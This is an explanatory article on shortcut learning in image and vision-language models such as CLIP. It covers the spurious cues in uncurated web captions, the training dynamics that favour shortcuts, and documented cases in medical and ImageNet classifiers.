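# Shortcut learning in large models trained on uncurated data, and its correction through human feedback

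## Shortcuts, weak labels and uncurated data

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who seemed, in the early 1900s, to read, count and do sums, tapping out each answer with a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse was right in 98% of trials with number cards when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% when nobody present had seen the card. In another test, Hans gave the correct answer 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when large blinders blocked his view. Pfungst concluded that Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, which questioners did without knowing it once the taps reached the right number.

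Models that learn from examples can go wrong in the same way, and machine-learning researchers call a correct prediction made for the wrong reason a Clever Hans effect. Such a prediction comes from a **shortcut**, a decision rule that fits the training labels by using something other than the intended concept. The **shortcut cue** is the input feature that the rule relies on. Hans used the jerk of the head, while an image model may use a watermark, a background, or compression artifacts from the camera. The **intended feature** is the part of the input that defines the concept the model's makers want it to learn, such as the numeral on the card. A **spurious correlation** is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not everywhere people use the model.

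These definitions stay close to those in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They add a refinement from a later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which treats the correlation as a property of the data and holds that a shortcut exists only once a model uses it. The survey also discusses where such correlations come from. Some are true of the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water than landbirds. Others arise from how the data was collected. If the waterbird photographs in a dataset happen to carry a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs don't, the signature predicts the label in that dataset and probably nowhere else. Careless web scraping can produce such correlations.

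Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to sort bird pictures by habitat, the model would need to use the background, and the bird would be the distraction. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore assumes that somebody has decided what the label should mean, which nobody has done for most data from the web.

### One picture and its caption

Weak supervision means training on signals that only loosely indicate the right answer, such as captions or hashtags found with an image. Uncurated data is data collected in bulk with little or no checking or balancing. Vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and texts, usually rely heavily on both. CLIP, the best known of these models, learns to place matching images and texts close together in a shared vector space.

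*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) uses the caption "at the game today!" as an example of how people really write about pictures. Suppose it accompanies a phone photograph of 37 people standing behind a floodlit football pitch. The caption names an event but omits the sport, the number of people, where they stand, and whether anyone is playing. The photograph also shows mown grass, white lines, floodlights and a sponsor's board, which often appear at games but are not themselves a game. A model cannot determine from this pair alone which of these things the word "game" refers to.

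Image captions rarely mention position, number, negation or time. Drawing on pragmatics, the study of how context shapes what people say, Kamath and colleagues argue that this happens because speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and skip what is obvious. They searched LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion web images with captions, for words that express these four things, then checked samples of the hits by hand. They roughly estimate that 0.1% of captions actually express a spatial relation, 1.7% a count, 0.1% a negation and 0.2% a relation in time. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

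They study poor reasoning in vision-language models rather than shortcuts, but the figure for negation is also relevant here. People rarely caption a photo of an empty pitch "no game today", even though such captions would help a model distinguish the pitch from the game.

The filters used when collecting such pairs in bulk would not catch this. *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes ALIGN, a model trained on 1.8 billion images with their alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Examples of these alt-texts include "motorcycle front wheel" and "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg". The researchers removed pornographic and very small images, texts shared by more than ten images, and texts that were very short, very long or contained rare words. None of these filters checks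 whether a text fits its picture, or what else the pictures with a given word have in common.

Hashtags are even looser labels. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018) used them to label billions of Instagram images without manual curation, and listed noisy tags and a biased selection of images as possible drawbacks. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) later did the same with 3.6 billion images and described the problems in more detail. Unlike #cat, a tag like #repost doesn't describe the picture. Users also leave out most of the tags that would apply, so a photograph of a cat can easily count as an example of "not cat". A few tags are extremely common, while most are rare.

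Curation is a matter of degree. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) lists 24 datasets used to train public vision-language models. They range from unfiltered pools of up to 12.8 billion image-text pairs to sets in which a trained filter selected the better pairs.

ImageNet, the standard example of a hand-labelled dataset, has a fixed list of classes (1,000 in the usual version) of roughly equal size, and people have annotated its images. A label means much the same thing from one image to the next, and at 1.28 million training images the set is small enough for people to study closely. Human annotation still leaves gaps. In COCO, a smaller collection whose captions annotators wrote for the dataset, Kamath and colleagues estimate that 3.7% of captions express a spatial relation and 10.4% a count, far above the web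 figures, but negation and time remain at about 0.1% each.

Hand labels don't rule out shortcuts either. The label "cow" on a photograph of a cow in a meadow is correct, but it doesn't indicate which part of the image is the cow, so a model can learn to rely on the meadow. Web data contains far more of these cues, and nobody knows which of them occur with which words.

### A thousand images in four groups

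A numerical example shows how hard a shortcut can be to detect. Suppose 1,000 photographs are correctly labelled "game" or "no game", and the only cue is a visible grass pitch. A **group** is the set of examples that have the same label and either all have the cue or all lack it, so there are four groups.

| Label | Pitch visible | Number of images | Typical picture | Accuracy of a classifier that reads only the pitch |
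|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | Yes | 490 | A football match | 100% |
| Game | No | 10 | Basketball in a gym | 0% |
| No game | Yes | 10 | An empty stadium | 0% |
| No game | No | 490 | A kitchen | 100% |

A classifier that labels an image "game" whenever it detects a pitch gets 980 of the 1,000 images right, or 98%, without having learned to recognize a game. It gets every image in both small groups wrong.

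Three measures describe this result. Here acc(g) is the share of correct answers in group g, n(g) is the number of images in that group, n is the total number of images, and K is the number of groups.

- Overall accuracy is the sum of n(g)/n × acc(g) over all groups. Here it is 0.49 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.01 × 0% + 0.49 × 100% = 98%.
- **Average group accuracy** is the sum of acc(g) divided by K, so that each group counts equally. Here it is (100% + 0% + 0% + 100%) / 4 = 50%, no better than tossing a coin.
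- **Worst-group accuracy** is the smallest acc(g), here 0%.

An ordinary test set measures the first of these. Researchers usually split the collected data at random into training and test sets, which gives both the same proportions, so a cue that predicts the label in one will predict it in the other. In a test set of 100 images, the pitch reader would make about two mistakes, too few to raise concern. The test can even favour the wrong model. A classifier that looked for people playing, and was right on 95% of images in every group, would score three points lower than the pitch reader.

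Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. The stars are always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons are in the other two corners. At least three rules can separate them, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. All three also work on new images from the same source. A simple network trained on the data learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons could appear anywhere. Only a test set that breaks the link between cue and label can distinguish the rules. Pfungst ran this kind of test when he used a questioner who did not know the answer, and he remarks that earlier examiners had neglected to alternate such trials with ordinary ones.

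The four groups closely resemble those in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

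The 97.3% average is an overall accuracy in the sense above, because Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the skewed training set. The test set itself has equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds. With one group at 60%, the unweighted average of the four group accuracies cannot exceed 90%, even if the other three are perfect.

The network's accuracy in the worst group was 60%, not 0%, so it presumably used the bird to some extent as well as the background. Real shortcuts are often partial in this way. On the training images, its accuracy was 100% in every group. It had fitted the 56 awkward pictures without learning a rule that carried over to new ones, so looking for training errors would not have revealed the problem. The gap also appears without pasted backgrounds. On CelebA, a set of real celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being a woman,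 the same type of network averaged 94.8% at telling blond hair from dark but scored 41.1% in its worst group.

Group measures are limited because someone must know the cue and mark every test image for it. Each additional cue that can be present or absent also doubles the number of groups, so two labels give eight groups with two cues and 2,048 with ten. For a collection of billions of web images, there is no list of cues to start from.

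### How a shortcut differs from noise and from ordinary error

It is tempting to file all this under "noisy data", but random label noise is a different problem. Noise in this sense means that some labels are wrong in a way that has nothing to do with what the image shows. Jia and colleagues conclude that the scale of their dataset can make up for its noise, and for random noise that is easy to believe, since the wrong captions pull in all directions while the right ones agree. A cue pulls the same way every time. The 1,000 photographs contain no label noise whatever, and ten million photographs in the same proportions would leave the pitch reader at 98% overall and 0% in the small groups. (The line blurs when mistakes are systematic. If a website puts the same wrong caption under every picture that bears its logo, the mistakes themselves create a cue.)

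An ordinary error is a failure at the intended task, such as missing a match because fog hides the players or they are too far away to make out. These errors become more common as the intended feature gets harder to see. Shortcut errors occur when the cue and the label don't match, even if the image is clear. For example, a model that recognizes matches by the pitch will always mislabel a clear photograph of an empty stadium. Overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of its training images that don't recur, differs from both because it can be detected by a lower score on an ordinary test set.

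The wrong answers are also the smaller part of the problem. The pitch reader gets 20 images wrong and 980 right for the wrong reason. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) points out that feedback on labels can correct a model only where its answer is wrong. A person who checked only the answers to all 1,000 predictions would object to 20 and approve the rest, so the reasons have to be checked too. An attribution map explains a prediction by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it, and is usually drawn over a photograph as a heat map. To correct a model using such a map, a person marks the regions that should or should not have counted, and the model then trains further on these marks together with the labels.

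## Why training settles on a shortcut

A neural network starts with random weights and no rule for telling a game from an empty pitch. Each training step computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Because the labels give the answer but not the reason for it, any feature that helps produce the answer lowers the loss, and a shortcut cue often lowers it faster than the intended feature.

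### What CLIP's loss rewards

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for texts. Each turns its input into a vector of length 1, and the dot product of an image's vector and a text's vector measures how well the two match. During training the model receives a batch of N image-text pairs and has to work out which text came with which image. Write s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and text j. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives the loss for image i as

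L(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N texts in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The temperature τ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. A mirror-image formula scores each text against all N images, and the full loss averages the two directions over the batch.

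In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768. They had first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly because people write such varied things about pictures. Predicting the caption's words in any order was three times as fast, and matching whole captions to images was four times faster again. They chose matching because it was the easier task, but an easier task can also be solved in more ways.

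Before the model has learned anything, it gives all 32,768 captions in such a batch the same probability, so its loss for a photograph of a football match is log 32,768, or about 10.4. If 1% of the captions concern outdoor sport, a model that recognizes a grass pitch and spreads its probability evenly over those 328 or so captions has a loss of about 5.8. Recognizing the players as well would reduce the loss further only where it helped separate the right caption from the other 327. If many captions described empty pitches, the model would have to recognize players to rule them out, but web users write few such captions.

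The loss depends on the image only through its similarities to the captions. A feature therefore lowers the loss whenever it brings the image closer to its own caption than to the others, whether that feature is a player, a pitch or a watermark. The similarities also determine how strongly training corrects the network. The derivative of L(i) with respect to s(i, i) is −(1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the right caption, so once p is close to 1, the network learns little more from this image.

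### Printed words that repeat the caption

Text inside the image may be the most useful cue for this loss. A pitch in the image narrows the choice to a few hundred captions, while a book cover whose title is also its caption can narrow it to one.

This is common in web data. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 image-caption pairs from the LAION collection by hand. In 20.7% of them, only the printed text in the image matched the caption, and in another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the picture did. So in about 40% of the pairs, the caption matched text in the image. Another 46.7% were pictures that matched their captions and had no text, 9.8% were pictures that matched but had unrelated text, such as a website's name, and in 3.7% the image and caption were unrelated. These shares depend on the researchers' judgement, and a sample of 500 can be off by a few points.

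A much larger automatic count had a similar result. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on nearly two billion LAION-2B images. The software found text in 54.6% of them, and a third of all the images contained at least one printed word that also appeared in the caption. About 15% of all caption words were printed in the accompanying image, or 30% counting near-matches, which allow for words the software misread.

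An image-caption pair in which only the text in the image matches the caption trains the model to read. In mixed pairs, the picture matches too, and Maini and colleagues leave open whether a model would learn from the picture or the text. Either would lower the loss. The effect of having two features that can each lower the loss is easier to see in a model small enough to calculate by hand.

### A model with two features

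The label y is +1 for "game" and −1 for "no game". The model receives two numbers for each image. The first, the intended feature, equals 0.2 × y, so it is always right but faint, like signs of play when the players are small in the frame. The second, the cue, is a visible pitch. It equals y in 98% of images and −y in the other 2%, as in the previous section's thousand photographs. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and predicts "game" if the score is positive. Its loss is the standard logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y × score)), averaged over all images.

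Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, pushes each weight by an amount proportional to the average of

y × feature × (probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label).

With both weights at zero, that probability is 0.5 for every image. The push is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the intended feature and 0.5 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.48 for the cue, so the cue's weight grows almost five times as fast.

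If the cue's weight is 3 and the intended feature's weight is still zero, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 4.7% where the cue agrees with the label and 95.3% where it doesn't. The push on the intended feature is now 0.2 × (0.98 × 0.047 + 0.02 × 0.953), or about 0.013. The table shows two more cases, also with the intended feature's weight at zero.

| State of the model | Push on the intended feature's weight | Push on the cue's weight |
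|---|---|---|
| Both weights at 0 | 0.100 | 0.480 |
| Cue's weight at 3 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Cue's weight at 3.89 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Cue's weight at 3, exceptions memorized | 0.009 | 0.046 |

The gradient toward the intended feature has fallen by 87%, although that feature still predicts the correct label for every image. Relying on the cue has removed most of the error that would have driven the model to use the intended feature. Pezeshki and colleagues studied this effect in 2021 under the name gradient starvation.

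A starved feature can still recover, because the exceptions continue to produce some error and the intended feature alone could fit every image. If training starts from zero and takes steps of size 1, the cue's weight passes 3 after about 30 steps. The intended feature takes roughly 1,800 steps to outweigh the cue in the exceptions, and from then on the model classifies every image correctly. With unlimited training, the intended feature's weight would keep growing while the cue's settled near 1.95, so the cue's share of the decision would shrink towards zero. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier general result that fits this behaviour. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear network trained by gradient descent ends up at the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples,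 which in this case ignores the cue.

Deep networks keep their shortcuts partly because training ends before they would drop them. Maini and colleagues note that training on web-scale data usually makes only one or a few passes over each example, though CLIP's training made 32.

A large network can also memorize the exceptions, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives as one reason why models with very many parameters are especially prone to shortcuts. The Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues seems to have memorized its 56 waterbirds on land. The last row of the table shows what happens once the model has memorized the 2% and they no longer produce any error. The push on the intended feature falls further, to 0.009, while the push on the cue rises to 0.046 because no remaining image contradicts it. Even unlimited training wouldn't help at this point,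 because the two features agree in all the images that still affect training. The boundary with the largest margin gives the cue five times the weight of the intended feature, so the model would misclassify every new exception.

It is uncertain which of these explanations applies to CLIP. Radford and colleagues considered overfitting a minor concern with a dataset of that size, which would make limited training the more likely explanation.

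### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature model, training relies on the cue because it is five times as large as the other feature. The two are equally simple, since one threshold on either is enough to sort the images. Shah and colleagues looked at features that differ in simplicity, which they define as the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. A feature whose values are negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the feature's range, it needs four.

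In one of their datasets, Shah and colleagues put a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the classes apart. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the test images so that it no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference, which shows that the network relied almost entirely on the digits. They call this tendency of standard training to settle on simple rules simplicity bias, and describe it as extreme in these tests.

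Another of their tests is closer to the case of the pitch reader. They added noise to the simple feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex features remained perfect predictors. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone, which made them less accurate than they could have been, even on ordinary test data. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training (training on inputs altered to fool the model) solved the problem on these datasets.

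All this evidence comes from purpose-built data. Shah and colleagues prove the effect for networks with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset, show it experimentally for deeper ones, and only conjecture that it holds more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier research relied on partly synthetic images because it lacked a general definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the bias for networks with one hidden layer. This strengthens the theory, but these networks are far simpler than CLIP.

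Other work suggests that simplicity bias and shortcut learning do not always occur together. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even when the data is balanced and contains no obvious shortcut, because a model may find one group of examples more complex than another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes cases where models adopt a cue that is no easier to learn than the intended feature, and where they prefer the cue because the intended feature is noisier. Models can therefore favor a cue early in training because it is strong or has little noise, as well as because it is simple.

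It's also doubtful that natural images often produce the extreme form. The Waterbirds network relied on the background only in part. An experiment by Maini and colleagues is more directly relevant to CLIP's kind of training. They added various kinds of image-caption pairs to a set of 180,000 and measured how much each kind improved object recognition. Pairs with the caption printed across the picture helped about as much as pairs with no print (0.27 against 0.23 on their scale of accuracy gained per million pairs). If the print had kept the model from learning visual features, the printed pairs should have helped less. The experiment was small, though, and the 180,000 ordinary pairs may have been enough for the model to keep learning visual features.

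### Camera settings and compression as cues

One can test directly whether a correlation in the data creates a shortcut by varying the correlation's strength while keeping the training method fixed. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) did this in *Invisible Shortcuts*, using cues that people can hardly see. JPEG compression, the camera and the camera's settings all leave faint traces in a photograph's pixels. The researchers call the information about these factors metadata, and they hypothesize that networks learn to detect its traces because it is correlated with what the pictures show.

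Cramér's V measures the correlation between JPEG settings and class labels on a scale from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when one fully determines the other. It is only 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 classes. Still, models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to metadata in all four network designs tested. This is suggestive at most, because the two versions differ in many other ways and the training recipes weren't identical.

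The controlled experiment used 22 combinations of JPEG settings. The researchers randomly assigned one combination to each ImageNet class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's combination with a chosen probability and a random combination otherwise. Compression carried no information about the class at a probability of zero and a great deal at 100%. The researchers trained the same network from scratch on each version of the training set.

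Sensitivity to compression was measured with a simple classifier that labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours in the network's vector space. In one setup, images of the right class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. The other setup reversed this. The gap in accuracy between the two setups, called distraction, would be zero for a network that ignored compression. After training on unaltered ImageNet, it was 2.7 percentage points, so the natural effect is real but modest.

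As the correlation became stronger, distraction grew, and a linear classifier could read an image's JPEG settings from the network's vectors more accurately. With no correlation, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance and lower than after training on unaltered ImageNet, which suggests that even the small natural correlation in ImageNet leads the network to encode these settings. Recognition of unaltered test images held steady under weak correlations and dropped under strong ones. But on test images recompressed in the same way as the training set, recognition improved as the correlation grew. A test set drawn from the same data as the training set, as is usual, would therefore have shown the model improving as it relied more on the shortcut.

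The experiment also suggests where in a network a shortcut takes hold. After ordinary training, JPEG settings were easy to recover from the early and middle layers but harder to recover from the deeper ones, where the information had apparently been lost. After training on images whose JPEG settings were strongly correlated with their classes, the settings became easier to recover from every layer. So did the amount an image had been resized, although the researchers had tied only the JPEG settings to the classes. The network seems to have become more sensitive to faint pixel traces in general.

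For captions, Stojnić and colleagues used about 40 million images in Re-LAION-2B, a later release of LAION-2B, that still carried their camera data. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found, for example, that pictures with football captions tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, used as the baseline. In the second, they strengthened the link between topics and camera settings by keeping only images from the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. In the third, they weakened the link by evening out the topics within each combination.

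| Subset of Re-LAION-2B | Cramér's V between camera data and topic | Distraction by camera type after training with CLIP's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.396 | Consistently higher than baseline |
| Baseline | 0.255 | Reference |
| Weaker | 0.166 | Tended to be lower than baseline |

To test distraction, the researchers had each network look for a matching picture taken with a different type of camera, among wrong pictures from either type. Networks trained on the weaker subset were also the best at recognizing what images show, and those trained on the stronger subset were the worst. Two other network designs gave consistent results. A classifier's accuracy at predicting the camera data from the vectors followed a less clear pattern. The researchers put more weight on distraction, which is reasonable, since a network can represent a cue without relying on it.

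This is good evidence that captions can create shortcuts in the same way as class labels. However, the networks were far smaller in scale than CLIP and were trained in batches of 320 pairs, compared with 32,768 for CLIP. Choosing images by topic and camera may also have changed other things besides the correlation.

### Data or training method?

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) concluded that Clever Hans effects in models trained without task-specific labels, a category in which they include CLIP, come less from the data than from the model and its learning algorithm. Their main reason is that models trained by different methods relied on different cues in the same pictures. For instance, CLIP treated photographs of garbage trucks as similar because of a printed logo, which two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, ignored.

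SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images alone. Training makes two altered copies of each image, mainly by cropping it and changing its colours, and rewards the network for giving both copies similar vectors. A person in the middle of the picture survives most crops, so recognizing the person is enough to match the copies. Kauffmann and colleagues think this is why both models overemphasize people. A logo in the corner is often cropped out, which would explain why the models disregard it. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and printed words and faces often help with this.

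Comparing CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because both differ. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images, while the other two learned from ImageNet photographs without captions. A better comparison is between those two and the ordinary classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues used as a baseline. It had the same architecture and learned from the same photographs, but with class labels, and it concentrated more on the objects themselves. The training task must therefore have had some influence on which features the network amplified.

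In the metadata experiments, by contrast, the method stayed the same and the data changed. Sensitivity changed with the data, under both class labels and captions, which makes it hard to argue that data generally matters less than the method. Lin and colleagues similarly found that text in training images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. They trained CLIP models under identical settings on subsets of three million LAION pairs. One of their networks recognized 20.4% of ImageNet images when trained on a random subset, and 19.3% when every training image contained text but no caption repeated it. The figure fell to 3.1% when at least 30% of each caption's words were printed in the image.

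Stojnić and colleagues also think the training method matters. They cite the DINO models, which learn from altered copies of images much as SimCLR does, as less sensitive to metadata than models trained on labels or captions. They attribute this to the lack of a semantic target that metadata could correlate with. Some sensitivity remains, they say, because both copies of an image share its metadata traces. The alterations probably matter too. SimCLR's include colour changes and blur, which disturb faint pixel traces, while CLIP's training altered images only by cropping them.

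The claim of Kauffmann and colleagues is plausible for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. People stood out without any labels or captions, and the cropping explanation would apply to almost any collection in which people tend to be in the middle of the picture. The claim is weaker for CLIP, because their own explanation depends on the data. Printed words help to match captions only if the captions repeat them. The captions therefore determine which cues help, within the kinds that the loss makes useful. A cleaner test would train several methods on the same images, each at several strengths of correlation, but none of these studies does that.

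With LAION-2B, data and method are hard to separate because a model helped select the data. The dataset's collectors used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption, and discarded pairs that scored below 0.28. Lin and colleagues found that text in an image tends to raise this score. Images with text averaged 0.336. The average fell to 0.297 when the researchers painted over the text, but only to 0.326 when they painted over random areas instead. In CC12M, a smaller web collection assembled without CLIP, about 6% of caption words appear in the images, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. Some of the captions that repeat text in their images, from which later models learn to read, may therefore be in LAION-2B because CLIP had already learned to read.

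## Documented shortcuts in image models

Researchers deliberately created the best-known shortcut in an image model. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As they intended, the classifier learned to detect snow. They wanted to test whether people would notice this when shown explanations of its predictions. The case shows that a classifier can learn such a cue when its training data contains one, but not that ordinary data contains many.

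In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that networks could identify a chest X-ray's hospital system almost without error. The clues included the small metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Pneumonia was much more common in some hospitals' images than in others', so recognizing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. A later review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the cues that influence medical image models.

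In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. About a fifth of its horse pictures happen to carry a line of text crediting the photograph's source. A Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that isn't a deep neural network, relied mainly on this text to recognize horses. Removing the text from horse pictures weakened the classifier's predictions considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

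A neural network trained for the same task ignored the tag and relied on the horse and rider, but it treated blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the others at the edges, and in aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. They missed the shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only after a program sorted the maps into clusters. Both models had excellent accuracy on the test set.

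### Medical classifiers built on CLIP

Each of these classifiers served one task, so its shortcut affected only that task. Developers reuse CLIP's image vectors for many tasks, so a cue that the vectors emphasize can affect every classifier built on them. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), the journal version of their 2024 preprint, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues call such effects widespread. They count CLIP and its descendants as unsupervised, although these models learn from captions.

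In the preprint, Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the first months of the pandemic, when few COVID-19 X-rays existed, they merged two collections. One, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contained 2,597 X-rays from a single hospital, all negative because they were taken between 1992 and 2015, before COVID-19. The other, gathered from many sources and hosted on GitHub, contained 342 positive and 193 negative X-rays. Every positive image came from GitHub, while 93% of the negatives came from the NIH.

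The researchers then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's vectors. Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the classifier's accuracies on positive and negative images, and the false positive rate is the share of negative images that it labels positive.

| Test images | Class-balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All (70 positive, 70 negative) | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only (70 positive, 25 negative) | 75.2% | 40% |
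| NIH only (45 negative) | 100% | 0% |

The overall figure of 88.6% is only 6.5 points higher than a classifier could get by recognizing the source alone. A classifier that called every GitHub image positive and every other image negative would get all 70 positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a class-balanced accuracy of 82.1%. Its false positive rate on the GitHub images would be 100%. The real classifier's rate was 40%, so it must have used something besides the source. The 40% is uncertain because it comes from 10 mistakes in 25 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%.

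According to Kauffmann and colleagues' explanations, PubMedCLIP treated positive X-rays as similar because of annotations printed on them. The classifier's evidence against COVID-19 also came partly from annotations in the upper right corner. Negative images from GitHub have different annotations from the NIH ones, which would explain why the classifier so often failed to recognize the GitHub images as negative.

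This account is plausible, but it rests on explanations and the group accuracies. The researchers didn't erase the annotations and test again. The two collections may also differ in their patients, their scanners, and the faint pixel traces left by cameras and compression, which Stojnić and colleagues studied. It is also unclear how much PubMedCLIP contributes to the problem, because a classifier built on any vectors could learn such a shortcut from a dataset in which all the positives come from one source.

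Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, directly tested the effect of colour on a skin cancer classifier. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images, using 3,629 pictures of melanoma and 4,000 of other lesions. Two of the features that counted most towards "not melanoma" responded to red or pink colouring. The researchers then doubled the red value of every pixel in the test images, up to the maximum. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The mean of the two fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so the average alone would not show that the classifier missed about twice as many melanomas.

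The experiment shows that redness drives the classifier's answers, but it is less clear whether redness is a shortcut cue here. Dreyer and colleagues describe it as a background artifact, but doubling the red value reddens both the lesion and the skin around it, and they accept that redness in the lesion itself can be a valid sign of melanoma. Recolouring only the surrounding skin would have separated the two effects. When Dreyer and colleagues retrained the classifier with random variation in redness added to the vectors, the loss on melanomas shrank from 20.6 points to 5.1.

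### Logos on trucks and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers for everyday photographs on the vectors produced by CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and compared them with a baseline network trained on class labels. The two tasks were to tell apart ImageNet's eight kinds of truck and its 16 kinds of fish. On the original test images, CLIP was the most accurate model in both tasks.

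The cue for trucks was a logo printed in the lower left corner of some garbage-truck photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a similar logo into all 400 truck test images, so its presence no longer distinguished the classes.

Many fish photographs show a person holding the catch, and this is much more common for some species than for others. The researchers used an object detector to find the test images that contained people, then reweighted the classes in this subset to balance them, so that the presence of a person gave no information about the species.

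| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people | Fish, only images without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| Trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

The truck result is the more convincing of the two because only the logo changed. With the logo, CLIP fell from first to second among the four models, barely ahead of Barlow Twins. Of its 78 mistakes, 43 (55.1%) were other trucks that it classified as garbage trucks. For the other models, less than 15% of the mistakes were of this type. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0%, which also suggests that the printed letters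 caused the errors.

One logo, which the researchers had modelled on a cue in the data, caused the loss of 4.5 points, or 18 of the 400 images. The loss depended on both CLIP's vectors, which make printed text easy to detect, and ImageNet's truck photographs, which make that text useful for classification. A classifier trained on CLIP's vectors with other truck pictures might not have relied on the logo.

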